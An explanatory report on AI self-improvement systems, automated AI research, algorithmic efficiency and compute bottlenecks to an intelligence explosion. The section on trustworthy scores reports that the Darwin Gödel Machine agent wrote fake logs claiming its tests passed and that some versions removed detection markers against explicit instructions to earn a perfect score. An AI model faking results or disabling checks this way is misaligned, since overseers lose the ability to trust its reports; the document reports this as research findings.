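The Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025, *Darwin Gödel Machine*) applies a similar loop to its own code. Its name refers to computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's idea of a program that rewrites itself only after proving mathematically that the change will help. Nobody can prove this for most changes to a real AI system, so the Darwin Gödel Machine uses a test instead of a proof.

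A coding agent consists of a language model and a "scaffold", the ordinary program around it that supplies instructions and tools. The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with one simple agent and improves the scaffold:

1. The system chooses an agent from an archive, favoring those with high scores and few descendants.
2. The agent examines records of its own attempts at programming tasks, proposes an improvement and writes it into its own code.
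3. The new agent attempts 10 tasks, and then more if it does well.
4. If the new agent can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent.

Over 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the share of tasks the best agent solved rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems. In a separate run, the share rose from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The improvements included more precise tools for viewing and editing files, and a routine that made several attempts at a task and chose the best.

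The archive can also keep changes that do harm at first, which evolution rarely does. Two of the changes that led to the best SWE-bench agent initially lowered the score.

The gains also carried over to other models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 59.5% in the scaffold that the system had developed with an older Claude model, compared with 19.0% in the original scaffold. Transfer between benchmarks was less consistent. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench did almost as well on Polyglot as the one that evolved on Polyglot, but the Polyglot agent raised the SWE-bench score only from 20.0% to 24.5%.

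Some evidence suggests that the system became better at improving itself. In a comparison run where the original agent wrote every change, and improved agents could not contribute to later rounds, progress soon tapered off.

### Successors in 2026

Later work has questioned whether a better coding agent is necessarily better at improving itself. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* reports that an agent's own benchmark score poorly predicts its potential for self-improvement. The paper's system instead rates an agent by its descendants' scores, and it outperformed earlier methods in less time.

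*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) improved the way agents diagnose their failures. The system compares one agent's attempts at different tasks, or two agents' attempts at the same task. By changing only the scaffold, it raised a fairly small Qwen model's score on Polyglot from 50.8% to 93.3%. A larger model from another company, DeepSeek, reached 96.9% with the same scaffold. These scores are so close to 100% that Polyglot can hardly measure further progress.

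People wrote the procedure that tells an agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine what to improve. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let the system rewrite that procedure too. The system evolved new procedures on two tasks, predicting which research papers a conference would accept and designing rewards for training robots. The researchers then used these procedures to create agents for a third task, grading solutions to Mathematical Olympiad problems. Over 50 rounds, the original procedure typically produced no improvement, while the evolved ones produced large gains.

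This is better evidence of a general ability to improve than a rising coding score, because the last task was new. But the starting agent scored zero on that task only because its answers were in the wrong format, so part of the gain came from fixing the format. According to the paper, the results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

In July 2026 the start-up Weco released AIDE², in which one agent rewrites the code of another agent that runs experiments. 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 reports that after eight days the rewritten agent beat a version that engineers had tuned for two years. According to Datawhale's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026), AIDE² found seven successive improvements without supervision that also helped on tasks it had not seen. However, nobody has shown that the improved agent is better at making the next improvement.

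| System | What it could change | What stayed fixed | Example of a gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | Programs that people chose | Goal, evaluator, weights of the Gemini models proposing changes | Gemini's training time fell by 1% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Its own tools and working methods | Model weights, rule for choosing parents, benchmarks | 20.0% → 50.0% on SWE-bench |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | Its own tools and working methods | Model weights, search rules, benchmarks | 50.8% → 93.3% on Polyglot |
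| Hyperagents | Its own tools, methods and improvement procedure | Model weights, evaluation, and the rule for choosing parents in the main experiments | 8.4% → 26.7% on Polyglot |
| AIDE² | The tools and instructions of another agent | Model weights | Beat a version that engineers had tuned for two years |

The rows use different models and tests, so their scores don't show which system is best. None of these systems retrained the model that wrote the changes, which limits how much they can improve. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026), a survey of the field, concludes that systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing them. It found no proof of self-improvement that reliably accelerates.

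### Quick trials and slow ones

In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy set an agent to work on the training code for a small language model. Each trial took about five minutes. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) reports that the agent tried about 700 changes in two days and found about 20 that worked. Together they made training about 11% more efficient. The knapsack experiment, by comparison, took weeks to test three drugs on each volunteer.

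About 97% of the agent's changes failed, but each failure took only minutes and harmed nobody. The agent also didn't need a theory of how language models work, because it could make a plausible guess and measure the result. Poor understanding is therefore a much smaller obstacle when trials are quick and harmless.

Trials of a new architecture can be much slower, because an idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one, and testing it at full size takes a great deal of compute. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect AI to help more with making existing models run faster than with designing new architectures. Datawhale mentions a benchmark on which most agents did not modify the core learning algorithm. So far, these systems have mostly improved the code that surrounds or runs a model rather than its basic design.

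### How much methods improve each year

If AI methods were already close to the best possible, quick trials would yield little improvement. Algorithmic efficiency, the best measure of recent progress, rises when developers need less compute to reach a given level of capability. If it triples in a year, they can match last year's model with a third of the compute.

Cunningham and colleagues collect most of the estimates below. The sixfold figure appears in the Google DeepMind report by Genewein and colleagues and comes from the research that combined scores from 38 benchmarks.

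| What the estimate covers | Gain per year | Gain if it continued for five years |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of small models | 1.5× | 8× |
| Pretraining of the largest models | 2.5× | 98× |
| Pretraining, from another study | 3× | 243× |
| The whole development process | 3.5× | 525× |
| Scores across many benchmarks | 6× | 7,776× |
| The whole development process, from a 2026 study | 10× | 100,000× |

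The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. A measure that covers only pretraining (the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text) leaves out improvements in fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and tool use.

The gain from a new method also depends on the size of the model. Suppose an old method needs 1 unit of compute for a small model and 1,000 for a large one, while a new method needs 0.5 and 100. The new method is twice as efficient for the small model but ten times as efficient for the large one. A researcher who tested only small models would miss most of the gain.

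The rest of the disagreement probably comes from poor data. Researchers have only uncertain estimates of how much compute developers have used to train models since 2024, and any error in those estimates carries over into the measured efficiency. A simpler comparison avoids this problem. Between 2019 and 2026, the training needed to match GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, fell by a factor of 700, or a factor of about 2.5 a year.

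Methods that improve by even a factor of 2.5 a year are unlikely to be close to their ceiling, though none of these figures shows where it is. Genewein and colleagues say that algorithmic efficiency has improved steadily for about a decade. Engineers have worked on the Transformer only since 2017, while brains evolved over hundreds of millions of years. Having a design that is already near its best seems to apply less to AI than the other human bottlenecks do.

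But this progress took more and more work. The total staff of leading AI companies grew two- to threefold each year between 2023 and 2025, according to Cunningham and colleagues. The estimates therefore don't show that methods would keep improving at the same rate without more people and compute.

### Parts with little left to gain

Some parts of an AI system are much closer to their limits than the system as a whole. If a kernel runs at 50% of a chip's maximum speed, rewriting it can at most double its speed.

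A large improvement to one part of a process may do little for the whole. Suppose training has two stages that each cost $50 million. If AI makes one stage ten times cheaper, the total falls from $100 million to $55 million. Even if AI makes that stage free, the total is still $50 million, and any further savings must come from the other stage. Cunningham and colleagues call this a "growth spurt" because progress accelerates and then stalls unless AI begins to improve the other stage too.

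AlphaEvolve made a kernel used in Gemini's training 23% faster, which shortened the training by only 1%. The kernel must therefore have taken up about 5% of the training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved only that 5%.

### Picking the low apples

Easy improvements also run out. Cunningham and Shetty compare an AI agent to a cheap robot that picks apples quickly but can reach only the lower branches. People are slower but can reach the whole tree. The fraction of apples left is

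*λ*e^(−*a* − *h*) + (1 − *λ*)e^(−*h*)

Here *λ* is the share of apples the robot can reach, and *a* and *h* measure how much searching the robot and the people have done, adjusted for their speed.

Suppose a tree has 100 apples and the robot can reach 60 of them. Each week it picks half of the reachable apples that remain. A person working alone on an identical tree picks 10% of all the remaining apples each week.

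| Weeks | Picked by the robot | Picked by the person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 10 |
| 4 | 56 | 34 |
| 9 | 60 | 61 |
| 20 | 60 | 88 |

The robot is far ahead at first, but the person overtakes it in the ninth week. Running the robot for longer or adding a second one would still yield no more than 60 apples. A better AI model is like a robot with a longer reach, so each new generation brings a burst of progress followed by another slowdown.

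Cunningham and Shetty support the model with results from a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Over 77 records, the training time fell from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes. Muon, a new method of updating the weights devised by humans, cut the time by 21%, and developers of much larger models later adopted it. Two improvements from AI systems saved about 1% each by making existing calculations run more efficiently.

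The comparison is already dated. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists a large automated search on the same kind of problem in which agents had exceeded the human baseline by August. AI has also achieved much harder results in mathematics. Genewein and colleagues mention a computer-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum computers.

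The model also assumes that picking one apple never reveals another. Cunningham and Shetty acknowledge that, in practice, a discovery like Muon can make new improvements possible. Their estimate of what an agent could contribute in March 2026 is also imprecise, at about a week of professional work in one place and about a month in another. The model explains well why a given agent runs out of ideas, but it doesn't predict how far the next agent will get.

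### Research without a score

All these searches had a number to improve. Much research has no such number, because researchers have to decide which question to ask and what would count as an answer. Kirgis and colleagues tested an AI agent on this kind of work, using two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet public. They gave the agent each paper's research question, and each paper's authors graded the agent's answer as if reviewing it for the conference.

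One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when the data a model receives has changed. The agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days for each question, $3,000 to spend on using the model, and additional compute for experiments.

The authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing faulty computing environments. Their initial hypotheses also resembled those of the human researchers. But they abandoned promising ideas after small, inconclusive tests. In the study of personas, the agent planned to spend up to 48 hours comparing three methods but settled on one after five hours. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

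AI reviewers pointed out many of the same flaws as the human experts, but the agents mostly added caveats instead of changing their approach. Both papers deserved rejection, so the experiment could not show whether the AI reviewers would have recognized a good one.

Two papers are a small sample. The graders also knew that AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach, but the quality was low enough that any bias probably didn't change the verdict. Repeating one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same problems. Newer models may do better, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some.

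It is also unclear how much AI progress depends on open-ended research. Genewein and colleagues attribute most gains in algorithmic efficiency to many small changes rather than a few breakthroughs. If they are right, agents could speed up AI development considerably even if they remain poor at open-ended research and are therefore less likely to invent the next Transformer.

### Why the score has to be trustworthy

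A search keeps whatever scores well, so a flaw in the scoring can lead to very poor choices. Random variation in the scores can do the same. Suppose a system tries 100 changes that make no difference, and the scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of the 100 will look about 5 points better than the original. Publication bias inflated the results of small brain-training studies in much the same way.

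Something like this probably happened in the Darwin Gödel Machine. On the 50 Polyglot tasks that guided the search, the agent's score rose from 14% to 38%. On the full benchmark, the starting agent also scored 14%, but the final agent scored 30.7%, so the gain was almost a third smaller.

Testing on new tasks reveals this kind of inflation, but it can be expensive. 虎嗅网 cites an analysis in which checking accounted for 75% to 94% of the total cost of self-improvement.

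Checking is harder still when no program can grade the work. *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision* (Tang, 2026) describes a single model that proposed ways of organizing a team of agents, tried them out, judged the results and then trained on its own work. After two rounds, its performance per unit of text was 1.2 to 1.6 times as high on four open-ended benchmarks. The result is promising, but a model can improve that ratio by writing less, without producing better answers.

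A system may also interfere with the test itself. Sakana AI, which helped build the Darwin Gödel Machine, reports in *The Darwin Gödel Machine* that the agent sometimes wrote a fake log showing that its code had passed tests, instead of running them. The agent later relied on the log as if it were genuine.

The researchers tried to use the search to fix this. They added markers that showed when the agent had really used a tool, and a score that relied on the markers to detect fake results. Many of the new versions reduced the problem, but some removed the markers, against explicit instructions. One of these got a perfect score because the software could no longer detect the fakes.

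Human training can also raise a score by more than it raises the underlying ability. But someone who learns to group digits into familiar dates can remember more digits. When the agent removed the markers, it changed its score without gaining even a narrow skill.

Varied tests can show when an AI system's gains are narrow, as they do with people, but AI researchers also have to prevent the system from accessing the tests. AIDE² reported some false speedups too, and 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 concludes that hidden tests and private scoring prevent cheating better than instructions do. Sakana AI's researchers discovered the missing markers because the archive had recorded every change to the code.

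## Adding compute, and where compute runs short

All the searches in the previous section used chips both to propose changes and to test them. A company that wants to search more or faster can add chips, whereas nobody can enlarge, speed up or copy a brain. But chips are scarce, and they could become the new bottleneck if AI systems take over more of the research.

### What more compute buys

Developers use compute to train models, to run them, to let them reason for longer and to experiment with new methods.

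Training with more compute produces a more capable model. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020. Estimates collected by Cunningham and colleagues imply that a tenfold increase in training compute adds about 15 points on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, so each year's fivefold increase would add about 10. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so more compute could explain much of the recent progress, though the estimate is rough.

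Running a finished model also takes compute, so a company with twice as many chips can run twice as many copies. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that if AI matched expert researchers at about today's running costs, one leading developer's compute could do the work of at least millions of top researchers. The leading companies now employ thousands. AI does not yet match expert researchers. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported that six models, including the two that led its index, had all fallen short of the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

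The cost of running a given model is also falling. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better chips and methods make the same work at least four times cheaper each year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years.

Developers can also use compute to have a model think longer about a single question, because many models now write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. One estimate is that switching to such models helps as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. But the extra reasoning uses compute again with every question. People can also think for longer, and stimulants seem to encourage it, but they are limited by the number of hours in a day.

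Experiments use a lot of compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, with less than 10% going to the final training runs of the models it released. The rest went to experiments, training data generation and unreleased models. The share for final training runs was 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies.

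These uses compete for the same chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity grew about 17-fold in two years, to the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s (a widely used Nvidia chip) at the end of 2025. Even so, serving customers took up about half of its compute that year. OpenAI's researchers also use more and more compute to run coding agents, which occupy chips that could otherwise run experiments. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the value of this use has recently doubled about every month.

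### Ten times the labor, the same chips

Suppose AI agents let a company do ten times as much research labor, such as thinking of ideas and writing code, but the company has the same number of chips for experiments as before. Labor, compute and the pace of progress each had a value of 1 before the change.

- If labor can easily replace compute, the pace might be the average of the two inputs. It rises to (10 + 1) ÷ 2, or 5.5. The researchers make up for the lack of experiments by thinking harder about each one.
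- If every idea strictly requires one unit of labor and one of compute, the pace equals the smaller input. It stays at 1, because nine out of ten ideas never get a test.

Economists describe the cases in between with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which companies change the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. The elasticity is infinite in the first case and zero in the second. If it is below 1, progress has a maximum speed, no matter how much labor is added.

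The table includes an intermediate case with an elasticity of 0.83. With compute fixed at 1 and labor at *L*, the pace in that case is (0.5 + 0.5*L*^(−0.2))^(−5).

| Research labor | Pace if labor easily replaces compute | Pace with an elasticity of 0.83 | Pace if both are strictly required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10× | 5.5× | 2.8× | 1× |
| 1,000× | 500× | 10× | 1× |
| 1,000,000× | 500,000× | 24× | 1× |
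| Unlimited | Unlimited | 32× | 1× |

At first the intermediate case looks fairly close to easy substitution. The difference becomes very large only when labor has grown by a factor of thousands, so we may not be able to tell from early experience with AI researchers which case we are in.

### Two estimates that disagree

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tries to estimate this elasticity from how AI companies had responded to prices. Compute has become much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If compute can easily substitute for researchers, companies should have bought far more of it per employee. With an elasticity of 2.58, for example, halving the relative price of compute would lead a company to use about six times as much per employee, while with an elasticity of zero the amount per employee would not change.

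The data consisted of 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The estimate was 2.58, which suggests that extra labor could replace compute quite easily.

Whitfill and Wu then tried a model in which researchers need experiments close in size to the company's largest models. Chips have become cheaper, but the largest models have grown so quickly that each of these experiments now costs more. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would make both inputs strictly necessary. In that case, AI could set off an explosion without more chips only if a fixed number of human researchers could too, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

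The data can't settle which model is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Their second model measures the number of large experiments by dividing research compute by training compute. Under their assumption, that number never changes, so the data can't show what happens when a company can run more large experiments.

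The one-third figure is also doubtful. Denain and Wu's later estimate implies that OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other research compute as on final training runs, although the two estimates may define training differently. An error of the same factor every year would not change the elasticity, but if the true ratio shifted over time, both results could be badly wrong.

Even the first result depends on how the price of compute is calculated. When Whitfill and Wu calculated it another way, the elasticity fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe the results of all their checks as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below the crucial value of 1.

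Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. They suggest that AI companies give teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and compute and compare the results. The experiment would be expensive, but using AI agents as the labor would make it cheaper. A company could also just ask its managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

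### Methods that pay off only at scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives reasons to doubt that results from small models reliably predict results in large ones. If they did, researchers could test most ideas with little compute. An earlier study had estimated that better methods made training language models 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed some of the best-known improvements from a small Transformer and measured how much more compute it then needed.

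At small scale, all the improvements they tested, including the Transformer, together made training only 7.9 times as efficient. Adding estimates from other research for the improvements they had not tested brought the total to about 76 times, which is still nearly 300 times too small.

Most of the missing gain seems to come from two changes that help large models more than small ones. One was the switch to the Transformer from the LSTM, an older architecture that processes text one piece at a time. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern Transformer to reach a fairly low level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. The other was Chinchilla scaling, a better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training text.

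Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these trends to the largest training runs of 2023:

| Change | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the early Transformer | 352× |
| Chinchilla scaling | 3.7× |
| Improvements that help about equally at every size | 2.6× |
| All of them together | About 3,360× |

The first two changes account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale, which suits gains that multiply.

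This is a long extrapolation. The largest Transformer in the experiments had 29 million weights, while leading models have many billions, and a small error in the trend would greatly change the figure of 352. The total also falls short of the earlier estimate by a factor of 6.5. The study ends in 2023, before companies began releasing reasoning models. But the gap between the LSTM and the Transformer was already growing within the range that Gundlach and colleagues tested, so that part of the finding doesn't depend on extrapolation.

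If future breakthroughs follow the same pattern, a company with millions of AI researchers but few chips could easily miss them, because a new architecture might even look worse than the old one in small experiments.

The finding also means that some of the yearly efficiency gains in the previous section, which look like progress in methods, come from growing compute and would stop if compute stopped growing. Suppose a company invents nothing and trains the same kind of Transformer with more compute each year. Its advantage over an LSTM trained with the same amount of compute will keep growing. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that efficiency would appear to rise by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, and not at all when measured against ordinary Transformers.

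### Why compute might matter less

The research organization Forethought thinks compute will probably limit AI research less than these arguments suggest. Its *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) starts with economists' estimates of how well labor can replace equipment in other industries. If those estimates applied to AI research, even unlimited labor could speed up progress only 2- to 100-fold. An estimate for American manufacturing implies a maximum speedup of about 6-fold.

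Forethought considers a maximum below 10 implausible. Extremely capable researchers could run smaller experiments, design them better and stop unpromising ones early, whereas workers in a washing machine factory have few comparable options. The economic estimates also describe the effect of hiring more workers, but AI researchers could become smarter and faster as well as more numerous. In a survey that Forethought cites, eight human AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at their company were as good as its best researcher. The median answer was six times, though eight guesses are weak evidence.

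Another argument is that better methods reduce the compute that experiments need. If a new method halves the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of that ability. This doesn't help if researchers need experiments close in size to the largest models, because those models keep growing. Forethought replies that such experiments have become scarcer over the past decade, yet methods have kept improving. Epoch AI's figures support the claim that these experiments have become scarcer. The compute used in a leading training run grows fivefold a year, while the capacity of newly sold chips grows 2.5-fold, so each year's new chips can support only half as many of the largest runs as the previous year's could.

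The reply shows that research does not constantly need very large experiments. But staff and total compute were also growing quickly, so we can't conclude that methods would keep improving with a fixed supply of chips.

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, measured more directly how far good judgment can replace experiments:

1. An AI model or a human expert chose experiments for one of eight AI research problems and interpreted the results.
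2. The same coding agent carried out all the experiments, so that differences in programming skill would not matter.
3. Each attempt had up to 40 hours of computing on one H100 chip.
4. Jaffe and Sherburn compared how much compute each model and the best human expert on each problem needed to reach the same score.

The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it could match their results with less than half the compute. This efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of the final results has doubled only about every 15 months, so the models have mainly become better at getting good results quickly.

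More reasoning seems to help. When Jaffe and Sherburn made an earlier model, Opus 5.0, keep thinking between experiments, its efficiency rose by an estimated 38%, though the interval around that estimate includes zero. Models are also getting better at predicting experimental results, and a researcher who can predict a result doesn't have to use compute to find it.

These were small problems with quick and reliable scoring. On four of them, Jaffe and Sherburn also withheld the scoring method, and the efficiency of two models fell by half or more, though with so few problems, chance could explain the drop. They also classified 540 of the models' final submissions by originality and found none with a truly new component. The experiment is good evidence that AI can waste less compute on small experiments, but not that it can do without large ones.

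In another test, better chips did not help. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) gave a research agent H100 chips in place of slower ones, and an automated reviewer's average score for its papers fell from 4.51 to 4.26. The agent was weak at designing experiments, so one would expect it to gain little from faster chips. As agents improve, a shortage of chips should matter more.

Forethought puts the chance of an extremely rapid software explosion at 10% to 40%. In such an explosion, better methods would improve AI as much as multiplying training compute by at least 100,000, within a year and without new hardware. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* simulates AI progress with fixed compute. It finds that progress over a year could easily be more than 3 times as fast as recent progress, and possibly more than 10 times. A speedup of 30 times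 would require a major change in how AI works. Chan and colleagues, who also take an explosion seriously, describe the evidence on compute as mixed.

### Chips, power and construction

If AI research needs more chips, its pace depends partly on manufacturing and construction. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, started building its first Arizona factory in 2021 and began large-scale production there in late 2024. Epoch AI reports that demand for AI chips still exceeds supply. It finds that the total computing capacity of the chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year, though it grew about sixfold in 2023. Each dollar buys only about 49% more performance each year, so buyers also have to increase their spending by about 70% a year to sustain the 2.5-fold growth.

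A single company can increase its compute faster than the world's supply grows by taking chips from others. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so even taking over all the rest would have increased its compute only 7- to 10-fold.

The chips also need electricity. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts AI's worldwide power use at tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York state's. New power plants can take years to connect to the grid. In the United States, the typical plant that opened in 2023 had applied for a connection almost five years earlier, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Some AI companies avoid part of the wait by generating power on site with gas turbines.

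A gigawatt data center takes about two years to build. The largest so far, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has computing capacity equivalent to 1.5 million H100s, and Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million by January 2028.

These steps are slow compared with writing software, but they are fast compared with the slowest human trials:

| Step | Approximate time |
|---|---|
| One trial of a change to a small language model | 5 minutes |
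| The knapsack experiment with single doses of three drugs | At least 3 weeks per volunteer |
| Training a leading AI model | 3 months or more |
| Building a gigawatt data center | 2 years |
| Building a chip factory | 3 to 4 years |
| Assessing in adults a change made before birth | 20 years |

A company that knows more chips will help can also start a larger data center before finishing the last one. This overlap is how the record for the largest data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, as Epoch AI reports, even though each one takes much longer than that to build. Researchers who edit or select embryos can't overlap their attempts in the same way, because each one depends on the results of the last.

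Still, overlapping projects do not help with a sudden rise in demand. If AI systems became able to do most AI research next month, they would spend the first year or two relying mainly on chips and buildings that companies had already ordered. A software improvement can reach every existing chip almost at once, which is why Chan and colleagues focus on an explosion driven by software alone.

Training time limits the speed of even that kind of explosion. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) shows mathematically that the time an improvement takes to reach the next model limits how quickly progress can accelerate. Suppose each improvement leads to one twice as large in the next model, and a new model takes six months to develop. The improvements can then double in size at most once every six months, however many researchers the company has.

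A company can shorten the wait by improving a model it has already trained, for example with more reinforcement learning, or by finding methods that need less training. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how much either approach can help. With a more efficient method, companies may also prefer to train a better model in the same three months rather than an equally good one in less time.

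## When improvements feed further improvements

If each improvement in AI leads to another twice as large, progress will soon be enormous, even if every step takes six months, but it will soon fade if each leads to another only half as large. The size of any single gain therefore matters less than how much it helps produce the next one.

### A toy series

Suppose the first improvement is worth 1 unit, and each improvement helps produce another that is *r* times as large. The total is 1 + *r* + *r*² + *r*³ + … When *r* is below 1, the total approaches 1 ÷ (1 − *r*) but never exceeds it. When *r* is 1 or more, the total grows without limit.

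| *r* | Total after 5 improvements | After 10 | After 50 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 4.1 | 6.5 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 1 | 5 | 10 | 50 | None |
| 1.1 | 6.1 | 15.9 | 1,164 | None |

After five improvements, the totals for *r* = 0.9, 1 and 1.1 are still fairly close, so it is hard to tell from a few early gains whether *r* is above or below 1.

The same arithmetic applies to a drug that makes its own developers slightly better at their work. The numbers in this example are invented. Drug A makes its developers 2% more productive, which helps them find a new version that adds another 0.2%, so *r* is 0.1. However many versions they develop, the total gain never exceeds about 2.2%. Drug B adds only 0.5% at first, but its *r* is 1.05. By the fifth version its total gain is larger than drug A's will ever be, and it keeps growing. If each new version took ten years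 to develop and test, though, the fifth would arrive 40 years after the first.

Nobody has measured *r* for a real drug. For stimulants it is probably close to zero, because the benefit ends when the drug wears off, and a more alert chemist can't make a clinical trial finish much sooner.

### The condition for acceleration

In AI development, several steps lie between one improvement and the next. Cunningham and colleagues describe each step with an elasticity, the percentage change in an output caused by a 1% change in one input, with the other inputs held fixed:

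1. Better methods make AI more capable. When algorithmic efficiency rises by 1%, capability rises by *c*%.
2. More capable AI adds to research effort, which combines the work of people and AI agents with compute for experiments. When capability rises by 1%, research effort rises by *e*%.
3. More research effort leads to better methods. When effort rises by 1% and stays there, efficiency eventually rises by *q*%. This is the "return to research".

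Progress in AI methods accelerates without any growth in human labor, compute or other outside inputs if

*q* × *e* × *c* > 1

The return to research already allows for ideas becoming harder to find. Suppose that 1% more effort speeds up the flow of improvements by *λ*%, and that 1% higher efficiency changes this flow by *φ*% even if effort stays the same. If researchers have already found the easy ideas, *φ* will be low or negative. For growth to accelerate, a 1% rise in efficiency has to increase the flow of improvements by more than 1%. Otherwise each year's improvements become a smaller percentage of what already exists. Counting both the direct effect and the effect through more capable AI, the requirement is

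*φ* + *λ* × *e* × *c* > 1

Subtracting *φ* from both sides and dividing by 1 − *φ*, which is positive as long as *φ* is below 1, gives

[*λ* ÷ (1 − *φ*)] × *e* × *c* > 1

The part in brackets is *q*. Researchers can't observe *λ* and *φ* directly, but when efficiency has grown at a steady rate, *q* equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort.

Feedback can speed up progress a great deal even if the product is below 1. If companies keep adding people and chips at a steady rate, feedback eventually multiplies the pace of progress in methods by at least 1 ÷ (1 − product). A product of 0.5 would at least double the pace, but progress would slow again if companies stopped adding people and chips.

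### What the numbers suggest

Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been tripling each year, so *q* is 1. They measure capability with Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, scaled so that *c* is about 6.5. In practice this means that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. The condition becomes

1 × *e* × 6.5 > 1

so *e* has to exceed about 0.15. Each extra point on the index would have to raise research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching from one to the other would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

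The estimate of the actual figure starts with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well short of the 15% threshold. If efficiency doubled, adding 4.5 points, research effort would rise by a little under 50%, but it would have to double to sustain the same pace. Productivity would have needed to rise roughly tenfold over the 16 points to reach the threshold.

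### Reasons to think 9% is too high

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. It comes from a survey, and people find it hard to judge how long their work would have taken without AI. METR (2026) had already criticized an earlier survey of Anthropic staff for its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

People may also report how much faster they work rather than how much more they achieve. When METR (2026) surveyed technical workers, the median respondent said AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question. Over 16 points, that gain in value is 2% to 4% per point.

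Even if engineers really did become four times as productive, research effort would not quadruple, because research also needs chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If labor's share of the cost reflects its importance, the fourfold gain raises research effort by a factor of about 1.6, or only 3% per point.

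### Reasons to think the feedback is getting stronger

An average over 16 points can hide a recent increase in the gain per point. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first ten points raised productivity to 1.3 times its original level and the last six raised it to 4 times that original level. The early points then added less than 3% each and the recent ones about 20% each, and the recent rate would be above the threshold.

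Cunningham and colleagues think the response is increasing, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 did far more for research than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They also cite a comparison in which Claude models released in 2025 made better AI research decisions than people about half the time. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute running coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, which suggests its researchers find the agents increasingly valuable.

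### Which inputs are guesses

The weakest input is *e*, for which Cunningham and colleagues say they have almost no evidence. No experiment has measured how much an extra point of capability adds to research.

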